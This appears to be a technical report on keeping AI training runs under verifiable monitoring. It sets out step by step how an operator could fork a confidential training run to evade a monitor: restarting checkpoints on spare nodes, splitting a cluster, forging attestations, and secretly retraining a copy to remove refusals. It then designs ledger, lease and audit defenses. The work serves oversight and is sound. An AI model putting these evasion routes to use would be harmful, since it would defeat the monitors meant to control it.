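A large model is spread across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so protecting each chip separately is not enough. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the chip does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) also found that the H100's multi-GPU mode encrypts only the connection to the processor. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both the memory and NVLink.

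Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows down a server with eight B200 GPUs. With 16-bit numbers, each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion that uses only part of its weights at a time. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. With 8-bit numbers, the slowdown rose to 24%. They assumed the protection was secure and did not test it.

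A trillion-parameter run needs many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They note that the protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. The data has to pass through the main processor, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on 1 October that customers could rent it. For connections beyond the rack, NVIDIA offers network cards with built-in encryption and attestation of the card. A confidential run across many racks would have to combine these parts, and the scenario here assumes that somebody has done so successfully.

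### Three things the operator might want

Readable weights would be the most valuable thing for the operator to obtain, because it could run them anywhere and alter them at will. The operator might also want a protected copy that answers queries without the monitor's knowledge, or one that it can train further on data it chooses.

A fork has to run the same measured code as the original to get the storage keys, so it can do only what the approved program allows.

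Forking a training run does not by itself give the operator readable weights. The approved program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and encrypts them again before they leave. A second instance does the same, so the operator just gets more encrypted files. To read the weights, the operator needs either a program that exports them unencrypted or a failure in the hardware.

A fork is useful to the operator when the program puts a condition or limit on exporting the weights, and unnecessary if the export is unconditional. Suppose the program releases the weights only if the model passes a safety test. An operator who can influence the random seeds could return to a checkpoint from before the test and try again until some version passes.

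Limits on outgoing data raise the same problem as the PIN guard's limit on guesses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting weights against the most capable attackers, places them in isolated networks with a cap on outbound bandwidth. If a device at the network's edge enforces the cap, all the copies behind it share one allowance. If each instance counts its own output in its own memory, every clone gets a fresh allowance. At one gigabyte a day, a single instance would need 2,000 days to send out two terabytes, while 100 clones that each sent a different part would need 20. (The program would still have to produce some output that could carry the weights.)

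A fork could also help an operator exploit faulty hardware. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from enclaves through a side channel. The operator could run a forked copy of the protected model on a machine prepared for such an attack and repeat the measurements as often as needed without disturbing the run that the monitor sees.

An operator could use a fork to query the model without the queries being logged. Training programs usually test the model at intervals by giving it prompts. If the program reads those prompts from the operator's storage and writes the answers back there in plain text, the operator can ask a fork any question without changing the program, though awkwardly. The fork reveals little more than the monitored run does if the measured configuration fixes the prompts and the program outputs only scores.

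The finished model is easier to misuse, because the program that serves it to users has to accept arbitrary queries. If that program sends log entries without waiting for confirmation, the operator can run a clone of it and block the clone's messages to the monitor. Phala's isolated enclave, which kept answering queries after losing contact with the blockchain, had much the same weakness.

An operator could fork a training run to train a copy of the model on other data. This is possible if the program trains on whatever the storage supplies and only logs it, because the fork can then learn from data that is never reported to the monitor. The operator could add material that the agreement forbids, or train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the measured configuration instead contains a hash of the whole dataset and fixes its order and the random seeds, the fork repeats the original's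 steps and ends up with practically the same model.

Sometimes an operator only needs to restore an old checkpoint. Sommer and colleagues warn that rolling back model weights can bring back known flaws such as backdoors. Restoring a checkpoint from before safety training would also produce a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The weights stay encrypted in both cases, so the operator benefits only if it can also query the restored model.

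*MammothDP* (2026), a smaller example, trains decision trees on private data inside an enclave. Its saved state includes the model, a random seed and a privacy budget, which limits how much the results may reveal about the people in the data. If an operator could restore an old state, the enclave would use the same budget twice, and the operator could gain information about the training data. To prevent this, the system checks a hash of all past inputs against a separate reference copy, much as Memoir does. The same risk may matter for a language model trained on private records.

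The survey by Briongos and colleagues lists cloning as not applicable to any of the seven machine-learning systems it covers, apparently because a hidden second copy of a model did not count as a meaningful exploit. It would matter to a monitor who has to know about every copy, so the survey's clean result for these systems does not show that an operator would gain nothing by forking a training run.

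### Restoring a checkpoint on spare nodes

The simplest way to fork the run is to start it again somewhere else:

1. The operator copies an encrypted checkpoint from its own storage.
2. It starts the approved program on spare nodes and keeps them from contacting the monitor or the original nodes.
3. The spare nodes attest themselves and ask for the storage keys. Their measurement is correct, so the key server releases the keys.
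4. The program decrypts the checkpoint, verifies it and continues from there with whatever data the operator supplies.

To fork a run, the operator needs enough spare confidential hardware and an excuse for requesting the keys. The excuse is easy to find because machines in a large cluster fail regularly and their replacements need keys. A key server that checks only measurements can't tell a replacement from an extra machine.

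The other checks don't help either, because the checkpoint and the attestation are both genuine.

A trusted counter would detect an old checkpoint, but not a second instance that loads the latest checkpoint and never saves. A fork used only to answer queries doesn't need to save, so even flawless rollback protection would not prevent it.

A signed training record wouldn't expose the fork either. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that adds an entry to an append-only chain for every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data, the optimizer's state, and the weights before and after the update. The system recomputes a random sample of updates to check that the trainer did what it declared. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19%.

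Such a record is good evidence about the run it describes. But suppose the operator copies the checkpoint at step 50,000, trains the copy on forbidden data, and lets the original continue honestly to step 100,000. The monitor receives a complete and truthful record of the original's 100,000 steps. A query for forbidden data correctly finds none, because that data went only into the copy.

### Cutting a running cluster in two

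The operator may be able to fork the run without restarting anything. Large runs often keep several complete copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over its own group of GPUs. Each replica works on different data, but after each step they combine their results and all apply the same update, so they hold identical weights.

Suppose there are two replicas, A and B, on separate racks:

1. Between two steps, the operator cuts the connection between the racks.
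2. A gets no answer from B, treats it as failed and continues alone. B does the same with A.
3. The operator leaves A connected to the monitor and gives B different data.
4. A's log shows the loss of a rack. The operator reports a hardware fault and connects a new rack in B's place.

No enclave restarts, so no startup checks run. B already has its keys in memory, so it does not contact the key server, and it loads no file whose version a counter could reject. The operator also doesn't have to copy a running enclave's memory, because the training program had already put the complete state on both sides before the cut.

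This route works only if each side holds everything it needs to continue, which depends on how the developers wrote the training software. To save memory, some programs keep only one copy of the optimizer's values and spread it over all the GPUs. Neither side has the full copy after the cut, so B has to load a checkpoint. B may be able to do this without the key server's help if its nodes kept the storage keys from their first start.

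The software also has to continue after losing members. Developers have a strong commercial reason to build it that way, because a run that stopped at every fault would waste expensive hardware. NVIDIA advertises that the connections inside its new racks keep working when a rack is only partly filled, and that they reroute traffic around a failed switch without interrupting the work. These claims are about the network inside a rack, not what a training program does when a whole rack disappears. If the program requires a majority of its original members, at most one side of a split can continue.

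### How much hardware a second copy needs

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Continuing the training takes more than the weights. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, notes that resuming from a checkpoint can require the optimizer's state as well. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter to decide how far to change it. A typical run stores the two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte version of it, and the two averages at four bytes each:

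2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes in total.

While it runs, the program must also store a gradient for each parameter, which is the correction it calculates at every step. At two bytes each, the gradients raise the total to 16 terabytes.

Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes. For a Vera Rubin rack, AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory. This gives the following minimums, without the working memory for intermediate results:

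| | To query the copy | To keep training it |
|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | 2 TB | 16 TB |
| B200 GPUs | 11 | 88 |
| Servers with eight B200s | 2 | 11 |
| Share of a Vera Rubin rack | About a tenth | About three quarters |

The weights fit on a single server if the serving program stores them at one byte each. Loading them is not an obstacle, because Sommer and colleagues read protected files at up to 13.3 gibibytes a second, and at that speed one server could read the full 14 terabytes in about 16 minutes.

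Memory sets only the minimum for training, because a small cluster is also slow. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit test, each protected GPU performed about 550 trillion operations a second. If 88 of them could maintain this speed, they would process

88 × 5.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 8,000 tokens a second,

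or about 700 million a day. This is optimistic, since it ignores the slow connections between servers. On the other hand, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token would train faster.

At that rate, training on 100 million tokens takes three to four hours. That may well be enough to change how a model behaves, for instance to remove its refusals. A trillion tokens would take almost four years, so an operator who wants to make the copy much more capable needs a cluster closer in size to the original.

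*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether monitors should cover only data centres above a certain size, and mentions 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents as possible thresholds. Eleven B200 servers at a separate site would fall below all three. Inside a monitored cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a copy for queries would occupy two servers, or 0.16% of the GPUs, and a copy for training just under 0.9%, so either could pass for spare machines.

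### When the operator owns the machines

The discussion so far assumes that no one can extract the secrets stored in the hardware. A developer with its own data centre can physically open its servers, whereas a company that rents servers usually can't, because the cloud provider guards the building.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use physical access to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail also works with the newer DDR5, so it can be used against the latest Intel and AMD enclaves.

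Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that an approved program is running in a genuine enclave.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation. NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*), so Chuang and colleagues were able to pass off another computer's attestation as their own and run GPU workloads with no protection while the checks succeeded.

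An operator gains more from forging an attestation than from forking the training run. The operator writes a program that decrypts a checkpoint and saves the weights in plain text, runs it on an unprotected machine, and signs a false attestation that the machine is running the approved code. Because the attestation contains the expected measurement, the key server releases the keys. The operator can then query or retrain the decrypted weights without any restrictions from the measured code.

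The published tests covered Intel and AMD servers, so they do not show whether the Vera processors in NVIDIA's new racks have the same weakness.

None of the manufacturers promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant cost trade-offs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA replied that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to GPUs.

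A software update would not be enough, because a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory, according to Intel, as reported by Chuang and colleagues. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes that organisations certify which machines they manage. This helps a customer who trusts a cloud provider's physical security. But the design assumes that no attacker has physical access to the certifying organisation's own machines. In the training scenario, the operator is the potential attacker, and its certificate would only confirm that it has that access.

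Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a software attack on AMD servers that let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations without physical access to the hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to concern the same flaw and lists firmware updates for it. A monitor can require such updates, but it has no comparable fix to require against the physical attacks.

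### Operators who write the code themselves

A sceptic could object that an AI developer has no need to fork a training run. The developer writes the training program, and a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. Including a debugging option that exports the weights would be easier than disguising a second run as a hardware failure. The developer could also keep a copy of the model from before the run moved to protected machines, or train another model on undeclared machines.

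The objection is right if nobody outside the company reads the code, and protection against forks then adds little. The objection is weaker once the monitor reviews the program and the key server accepts only the reviewed version. The operator then has to get an export function past the reviewers, and the function remains in the code as evidence. A fork requires no suspicious code, because it may rely on a program that keeps running after half its members disappear, which most reviewers would regard as good engineering.

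Training in secret from the beginning is also much more expensive. The operator would have to pay for the whole run again, while two servers are enough to query an existing model.

The objection does not apply to an operator running someone else's program, such as a cloud provider hosting a developer's training run. The provider can't add an export function, but it controls the storage, network and spare machines, which are all that either route requires. A provider willing to tamper with its own servers could instead forge attestations, which is a stronger attack. Forking is therefore most useful to someone who controls the machines only through software, such as a rogue administrator.

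## Preventing a training run from being forked and checking that it was not

An operator can fork a training run by loading a checkpoint on spare nodes or by splitting a running cluster in two. No published system appears to defend against both attacks, but a designer could do so by combining a ledger, single-use key release and leases. This design assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, so it is meant to stop an operator who controls the machines only through software.

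For example, a trillion-parameter run might use 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. Each training step takes ten seconds, and the program saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, or 60 steps.

### One identity and one ledger

The monitor registers the run before it starts. It draws a random number r and computes

run identity = H(program measurement ‖ dataset hash ‖ ledger identity ‖ r).

The formula includes the ledger's identity because the operator could otherwise connect a second group of nodes to a second ledger. As with Nimble's group identity, each node receives the run identity along with the decryption keys and never reads it from the operator's storage.

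The program then appends an entry to the ledger for every checkpoint. As in Nimble, the checkpoint itself stays in ordinary storage, and the ledger accepts only one entry at each position. An entry contains:

- the run identity and the number of the current step;
- the digest of the checkpoint;
- a hash of the data and random seeds for the next 60 steps.

The last item follows Memoir's approach, so an operator who restarts the run from its latest checkpoint can't supply different data the second time.

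*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a simpler training ledger. After each step, it records the step number, the documents used, some test results and a commitment to the new weights. An auditor checks the dataset's hash, replays the chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and looks for inconsistent results. The auditor can then detect later changes to the record, but an operator could still try several batches and record only one, because the ledger records each batch after it is used.

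### Recording starts as well as saves

A group that loads the latest checkpoint and only answers questions never saves anything, so it never needs a ledger entry. The key server therefore has to record every start:

1. Each node creates a key pair when it boots and includes the public key in its attestation.
2. The key server checks the attestations and rejects any public key it has seen before.
3. It appends a start entry with the run identity, the latest checkpoint's digest and the public keys of all the nodes.
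4. Once it has a receipt, it encrypts the storage keys to those public keys and sends them out.
5. It never releases keys for that entry again. If a crash interrupts the start, the nodes need a new entry.

The key server must have the ledger's receipt before it sends the keys. Otherwise, the operator could cut the server off just after it sends them, leaving a group that can run but isn't recorded in the ledger.

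The check for repeated public keys addresses a weakness that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes. On some cloud platforms, a virtual machine's attestation key is part of its saved state. A host that copies this state also copies the key, so an outside party can't tell the two machines apart.

CVM-Store, the storage system by Sommer and colleagues, comes closest to this procedure because a trusted party must approve each restart. To move a virtual machine to another host, the trusted party removes the old instance from the counter service and then adds the new one. Attestation takes about 188 milliseconds. CVM-Store does this for individual machines, but a training run needs it for a whole cluster at once.

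### A minimum cluster size

So far, an operator with a plausible excuse could still ask for keys for two servers, which is enough to query the model. The key server can prevent this by refusing any list with fewer than, say, 1,000 nodes. The program must also stop whenever fewer than 1,000 of the listed nodes are taking part, whether it is running training steps or test prompts.

An operator who cuts the cluster in two then needs 1,000 nodes on each side. If n is the number of listed nodes and m the minimum, the operator has to find

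2m − n = 2 × 1,000 − 1,250 = 750

additional servers, or 6,000 GPUs. That is much harder to explain as a stock of spares than two servers, but a company with several large clusters may have them:

1. The operator isolates 1,000 of the 1,250 nodes and reports a failed network switch.
2. The other 250 nodes stop because there are too few of them.
3. The operator adds 750 servers to these 250 and requests a new start. The key server records it and releases the keys.
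4. The 1,000 isolated nodes still have the weights and their keys in memory, and there are enough of them to continue.

The key server followed its rules, and every ledger entry is true. The key server can't order the isolated nodes to stop, because the operator can block the message.

### Leases for running nodes

Permission to run therefore has to expire by itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise concludes that a licence that needs renewal is the only reliable way to shut down AI chips remotely, since their owner can block a stop signal.

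A lease gives its holder permission to use something for a limited time. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) mentions limiting the number of enclaves that run at once as one use. In the training run, each node has a ten-minute lease and every minute asks a lease server to renew it. The node signs each request with its own key and includes a new random number, so the operator can't pass one node's renewal to another. A node whose lease expires erases its weights and keys.

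Trach and colleagues require the lease period that the node counts to lie entirely within the period that the server counts. The node therefore starts counting when it sends its request, and the server starts when it replies. If a lease lasts ten minutes and the operator delays the reply by four, the node has six minutes left when the reply arrives, but the server still waits the full ten before it treats the node as stopped.

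The key server can now approve a replacement group safely. The nodes it can still reach erase their keys and sign a statement saying so. If fewer than 1,000 nodes are unaccounted for, they can't run on their own, so the new group can start at once. If 1,000 or more are missing, as in the attack above, the key server waits until their leases expire.

An operator can also interrupt an enclave after it has checked its lease but before it acts. T-Lease prevents this on some Intel processors with a feature that cancels an operation if it is interrupted. The host can similarly pause a confidential virtual machine, because it decides when the machine runs (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). A paused node could complete one more step or answer one more prompt when it resumes, so the program should check the lease before every step and every answer.

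A lease can also count work instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licences that expire after a set number of operations. The ledger can impose a similar limit if the program trains only on data listed in the latest entry, since an isolated group then stops after at most 60 steps. This needs no clock, but the operator can pause the group and use the remaining steps much later. The limit also doesn't cover test prompts unless the program counts those too. It makes sense to limit both time and work.

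### Clocks that the operator cannot slow down

A time-based lease fails if the operator can slow the node's clock. Intel (2025) warns that a TDX virtual machine must treat its calendar clock as "untrusted and insecure", but the lease only requires the node to measure elapsed time, not to know the date.

TDX provides a dependable counter. It starts at zero when the host creates the virtual machine and only moves forward. The host chooses the counter's frequency at the start, but the virtual machine can read that frequency.

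AMD offers a similar feature called Secure TSC. According to *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023), it prevents the host from making time appear to run backwards or absurdly fast. The host can set the clock's frequency before launch, and the virtual machine reads it from a register that the host can't access (Chaturvedi and Dadhania, *KVM*). If the host intercepts the clock readings anyway, Linux is meant to shut the virtual machine down (Dadhania, *x86/sev*, 2025). The training program should refuse to start on AMD machines without Secure TSC.

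Even an honest clock is slightly inaccurate. In another Linux change from 2025, Dadhania notes that the frequency AMD reports typically differs from the real one by about 0.2%. Over ten minutes, this amounts to

600 s × 0.002 = 1.2 s,

so the lease server should wait a few seconds longer than the lease lasts.

Older alternatives are weaker. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, explain that newer SGX enclaves can read the processor's counter directly, but the operating system can change it whenever it interrupts them. TriHaRd responds by having a group of enclaves compare their clocks with one another and with an outside time server. A TPM also has a clock, but an attacker can misconfigure it so that it runs up to 32.5% too slow or too fast. At the slow extreme, a ten-minute lease would last

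600 ÷ 0.675 ≈ 889 seconds,

or almost 15 minutes. Reading a signed time from a TPM also takes 50 to 600 milliseconds, as Trach and colleagues report.

### What the protection costs

The ledger costs very little. If the whole cluster waits 30 milliseconds for each append, as with Nimble on replicated storage, the time lost is

0.03 ÷ 600 = 0.005%

with one entry every ten minutes, and

0.03 ÷ 10 = 0.3%

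with one entry for every step. Sommer and colleagues put the delay of existing freshness services at 1 to 76 milliseconds per update. The slowest of these would still cost only 0.013% every ten minutes, or 0.76% at every step.

Computing the digest can take longer than recording it. A full checkpoint of 14 terabytes is about 11 gigabytes per server. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, one processor core computed SHA-256 hashes at roughly a gigabyte per second, so hashing one server's share would take a single core about 11 seconds. Several cores can split this work while the GPUs continue training. CVM-Store avoids most of the hashing by building its digest from tags that the encryption already produces.

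The interval between entries determines how much the operator can rerun. If the cluster maintains the speed assumed earlier for protected B200s, it processes

10,000 × 5.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 920,000 tokens a second.

That is 9 million tokens per step and 550 million in ten minutes. A hundred million tokens may be enough to remove a model's refusals, so ten minutes of unrecorded training could matter. But if each entry fixes the next data and seeds, the operator can only repeat the same 550 million tokens. If the program accepts data that no entry has fixed, it is safer to write an entry before every step.

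The program must also hold back test results until the ledger has recorded the checkpoint they belong to. Otherwise, an operator could interrupt the run repeatedly and collect results from every attempt.

Leases could delay a run more than the other safeguards. If a large run restarted 419 times in 54 days and waited ten minutes each time, it would lose about 70 hours, or 5.4% of its time. The minimum cluster size avoids most of these waits, because an ordinary fault affects far fewer than 1,000 nodes. Some of the waiting would also overlap with time the run loses anyway. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the default timeout for detecting a failed connection is about ten minutes, although ByteDance's own checks detected the listed faults within a minute.

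If the lease server is down for longer than a lease lasts, the entire run will stop. With ten-minute leases renewed every minute, the run can survive an outage of about nine minutes.

### Hundreds of restarts to explain

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is still one of the most thoroughly documented runs in public records. It used 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78% of these failures to hardware. It also cites a ByteDance run on more than 10,000 GPUs that had over 100 recoveries in several weeks.

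Failures still occur on newer chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of logs from a cluster of 504 B200s and concludes that failures are a structural characteristic of large training runs.

Meta's record works out at one failure per 2,100 GPU-days. If the same rate applied today, an auditor would have to account for the following numbers:

| GPUs | Unexpected restarts per day | In 90 days |
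|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 5 | about 430 |
| 100,000 | about 47 | about 4,300 |

Planned stops come on top, for example to change the training settings or move machines.

Nobody can investigate 47 restarts a day by hand, but software can check most of them. A restart is routine if the start entry lists the latest checkpoint and enough nodes, and if the previous group had stopped or was too small to continue. An auditor can then concentrate on the exceptions and a random sample of the routine ones.

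The kind of fault the operator reported can help in choosing the sample. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that restarting the processes often clears a software failure, whereas a hardware fault requires someone to repair, replace or exclude the affected part. A genuine hardware fault should therefore leave a repair order or a replacement part with a serial number. If a thousand nodes reportedly failed together and came back without a repair, they are worth visiting.

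Some restarts have to go back further than the latest checkpoint because a silent fault may have corrupted the newest ones. *SCOUT* describes returning to the latest checkpoint known to be complete and clean. But an operator could use possible corruption as an excuse to return to a version from before safety training.

The monitor should therefore sign any such return, and the ledger should record it as a new entry, as in Rebound, the design by Burke and colleagues. The entry should also list the training steps to be abandoned. To avoid delays at night, the monitor could approve in advance a limited number of returns that go back no more than an hour and do not undo safety training.

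### Who runs the ledger

The ledger, the key server and the lease server together determine which group is the real one, so anyone who controls all three can create a second group.

If the operator runs all three, it can set up a second ledger and release the keys to a hidden cluster, while the monitor still sees a perfect record of the registered run. If the monitor runs the key server and the operator runs only the ledger, a second ledger no longer works because its identity is wrong. But an operator with physical access to the ledger's machines might extract their keys and sign false receipts.

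Several companies could run the ledger together. Since each has physical access to its own machine, the group should be able to tolerate members that lie. With four companies and a quorum of three, one dishonest company can't create a second history, but two that cooperate can. The members would also learn when a competitor saves checkpoints, how often its machines fail and how large its cluster is, even though the digests reveal nothing about the model.

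A regulator has no commercial reason to help the operator cheat, but it could secretly approve a second start for a favoured company or its own military, and the ledger shown to foreign governments would contain no evidence of it.

Several governments could share control under an international agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a policy in which a licence from any one of a set of governments is enough. This prevents one government from shutting down everyone's chips, but it would also let two governments fork a training run by approving different groups. Preventing forks requires approval from a quorum of governments on one shared ledger.

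*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could be built to run only with approval from several independent parties. Designing and manufacturing such chips would take years, and replacing those already in use would take longer.

### Evidence from outside the enclaves

No ledger records a copy that runs on undeclared machines or gets its keys with a forged attestation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) separates two questions that a monitor must answer: whether it has accounted for every chip and whether the known chips do what the operator declares.

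An inventory addresses the first question. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing use from the number of chips, their peak speed, and how heavily and how long the customer used them. Providers would report the totals twice a year. This might expose 6,000 unexplained GPUs, but probably not a small copy. Meta's run had more than 90% effective training time, so failures and restarts may have used up to 88,000 of its 885,000 GPU-days. A hidden copy that trains on 88 GPUs for 54 days uses fewer than 5,000 GPU-days.

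Power measurements can help to check whether a training run was forked. Training draws power in a regular rhythm because the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of training runs at a site that claims to run only inference (answering users' queries), with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the best method of hiding the rhythm, 87% of runs were still detected within a day, and training an equally good model took 93% more computing.

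These results come from simulated power data and don't transfer directly to forks. The monitored site already trains a model, so detecting a training rhythm doesn't show that the run was forked. The simulation includes four small training runs as normal background, each with 1.25% of the computing power. A forked copy on 88 of 10,000 GPUs would use 0.9%, less than any of them.

Sensors on individual servers are more sensitive. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current during permitted work (inference and idling). A detector trained only on these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with hidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

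Such sensors suit a cluster's spare servers, which should be idle. But on a server meant to answer queries, a hidden copy that also answers queries would probably look normal. The monitor also has to be sure what the machine is doing while making the recordings that set the alarm threshold. About 90 seconds of training in those recordings was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, without causing any extra false alarms.

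(In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* could still state that no published study had measured false alarms for power-based detection. The two studies above have begun to fill that gap, one with simulated data and the other with a single GPU.)

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks. A hidden copy of the training run that answers queries has to receive prompts and return answers, and one that trains on other data has to get that data from somewhere. The record could expose both kinds of copy if all traffic into and out of the cluster passes through the gateway. It would miss data read from storage that the operator connects behind the gateway.

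Rerunning parts of the training shows whether the declared record is true. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to a series of checkpoints on a ledger. Only then does a random draw decide which segments a verifier will repeat. The 54-day run would have 7,776 ten-minute segments. If 1% of them were false and every false one failed the check, repeating 300 would expose at least one with probability

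1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This would take 50 hours on a cluster of the same size and still wouldn't detect a fork, because every segment of the original run is genuine. A public register wouldn't detect one either. *Training Witnesses* describes a website where developers can stream their training records, but nobody would submit a hidden run to it.

### A checklist for the auditor

Documents can satisfy some of these checks, but for the most important ones the auditor should attempt the attack on a test cluster.

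| What to check | Attack it excludes | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers have read the program, and its test prompts are fixed or logged | Exporting weights or querying the model through approved code | A rebuilt program with the same measurement as the attested nodes |
| The monitor registered the run and its ledger | A second group with its own ledger | The signed registration, and a test in which nodes reject another identity |
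| Every checkpoint has a ledger entry | Restarting from an old checkpoint | A complete chain of receipts, and a failed attempt to load an old file |
| Entries fix data and seeds before use | Rerunning steps with other data or a luckier draw | Entries that precede the steps, and a randomly chosen segment that gives the same result |
| Each start entry releases keys once | Loading a checkpoint on spare nodes | Key-server records that match the start entries one to one |
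| No node key appears twice | Copying a virtual machine with its attestation key | A register of all node keys, and a rejected duplicate |
| The minimum cluster size covers training and prompts | A small hidden copy | A test cluster that stops when it is one node short |
| Nodes erase weights and keys when a lease expires | Cutting the cluster in two | A test in which isolated nodes stop on time |
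| Leases use TDX's counter or AMD's Secure TSC | Slowing the clock to extend a lease | Code that refuses other clocks, and a waiting time that allows for clock error |
| The monitor approves every return to an older checkpoint | Undoing safety training under the pretext of a fault | Signed entries with reasons, compared with repair records |
| No single party controls the ledger, key server and lease server | Secret approval of a second group | Contracts, access lists and quorum rules that name the separate parties |
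| Every copy of the finished model has its own start entry and lease | An unlogged copy that answers queries | A list of running copies that matches the ledger and the gateway's traffic records |
| The operator has no unsupervised physical access | Forging attestations with extracted keys | Guards, seals and cameras under someone else's control, and current firmware |
| The monitor has counted the chips and measures idle servers itself | A copy on undeclared or supposedly idle machines | Serial numbers checked on site, and sensors that detect a test workload |
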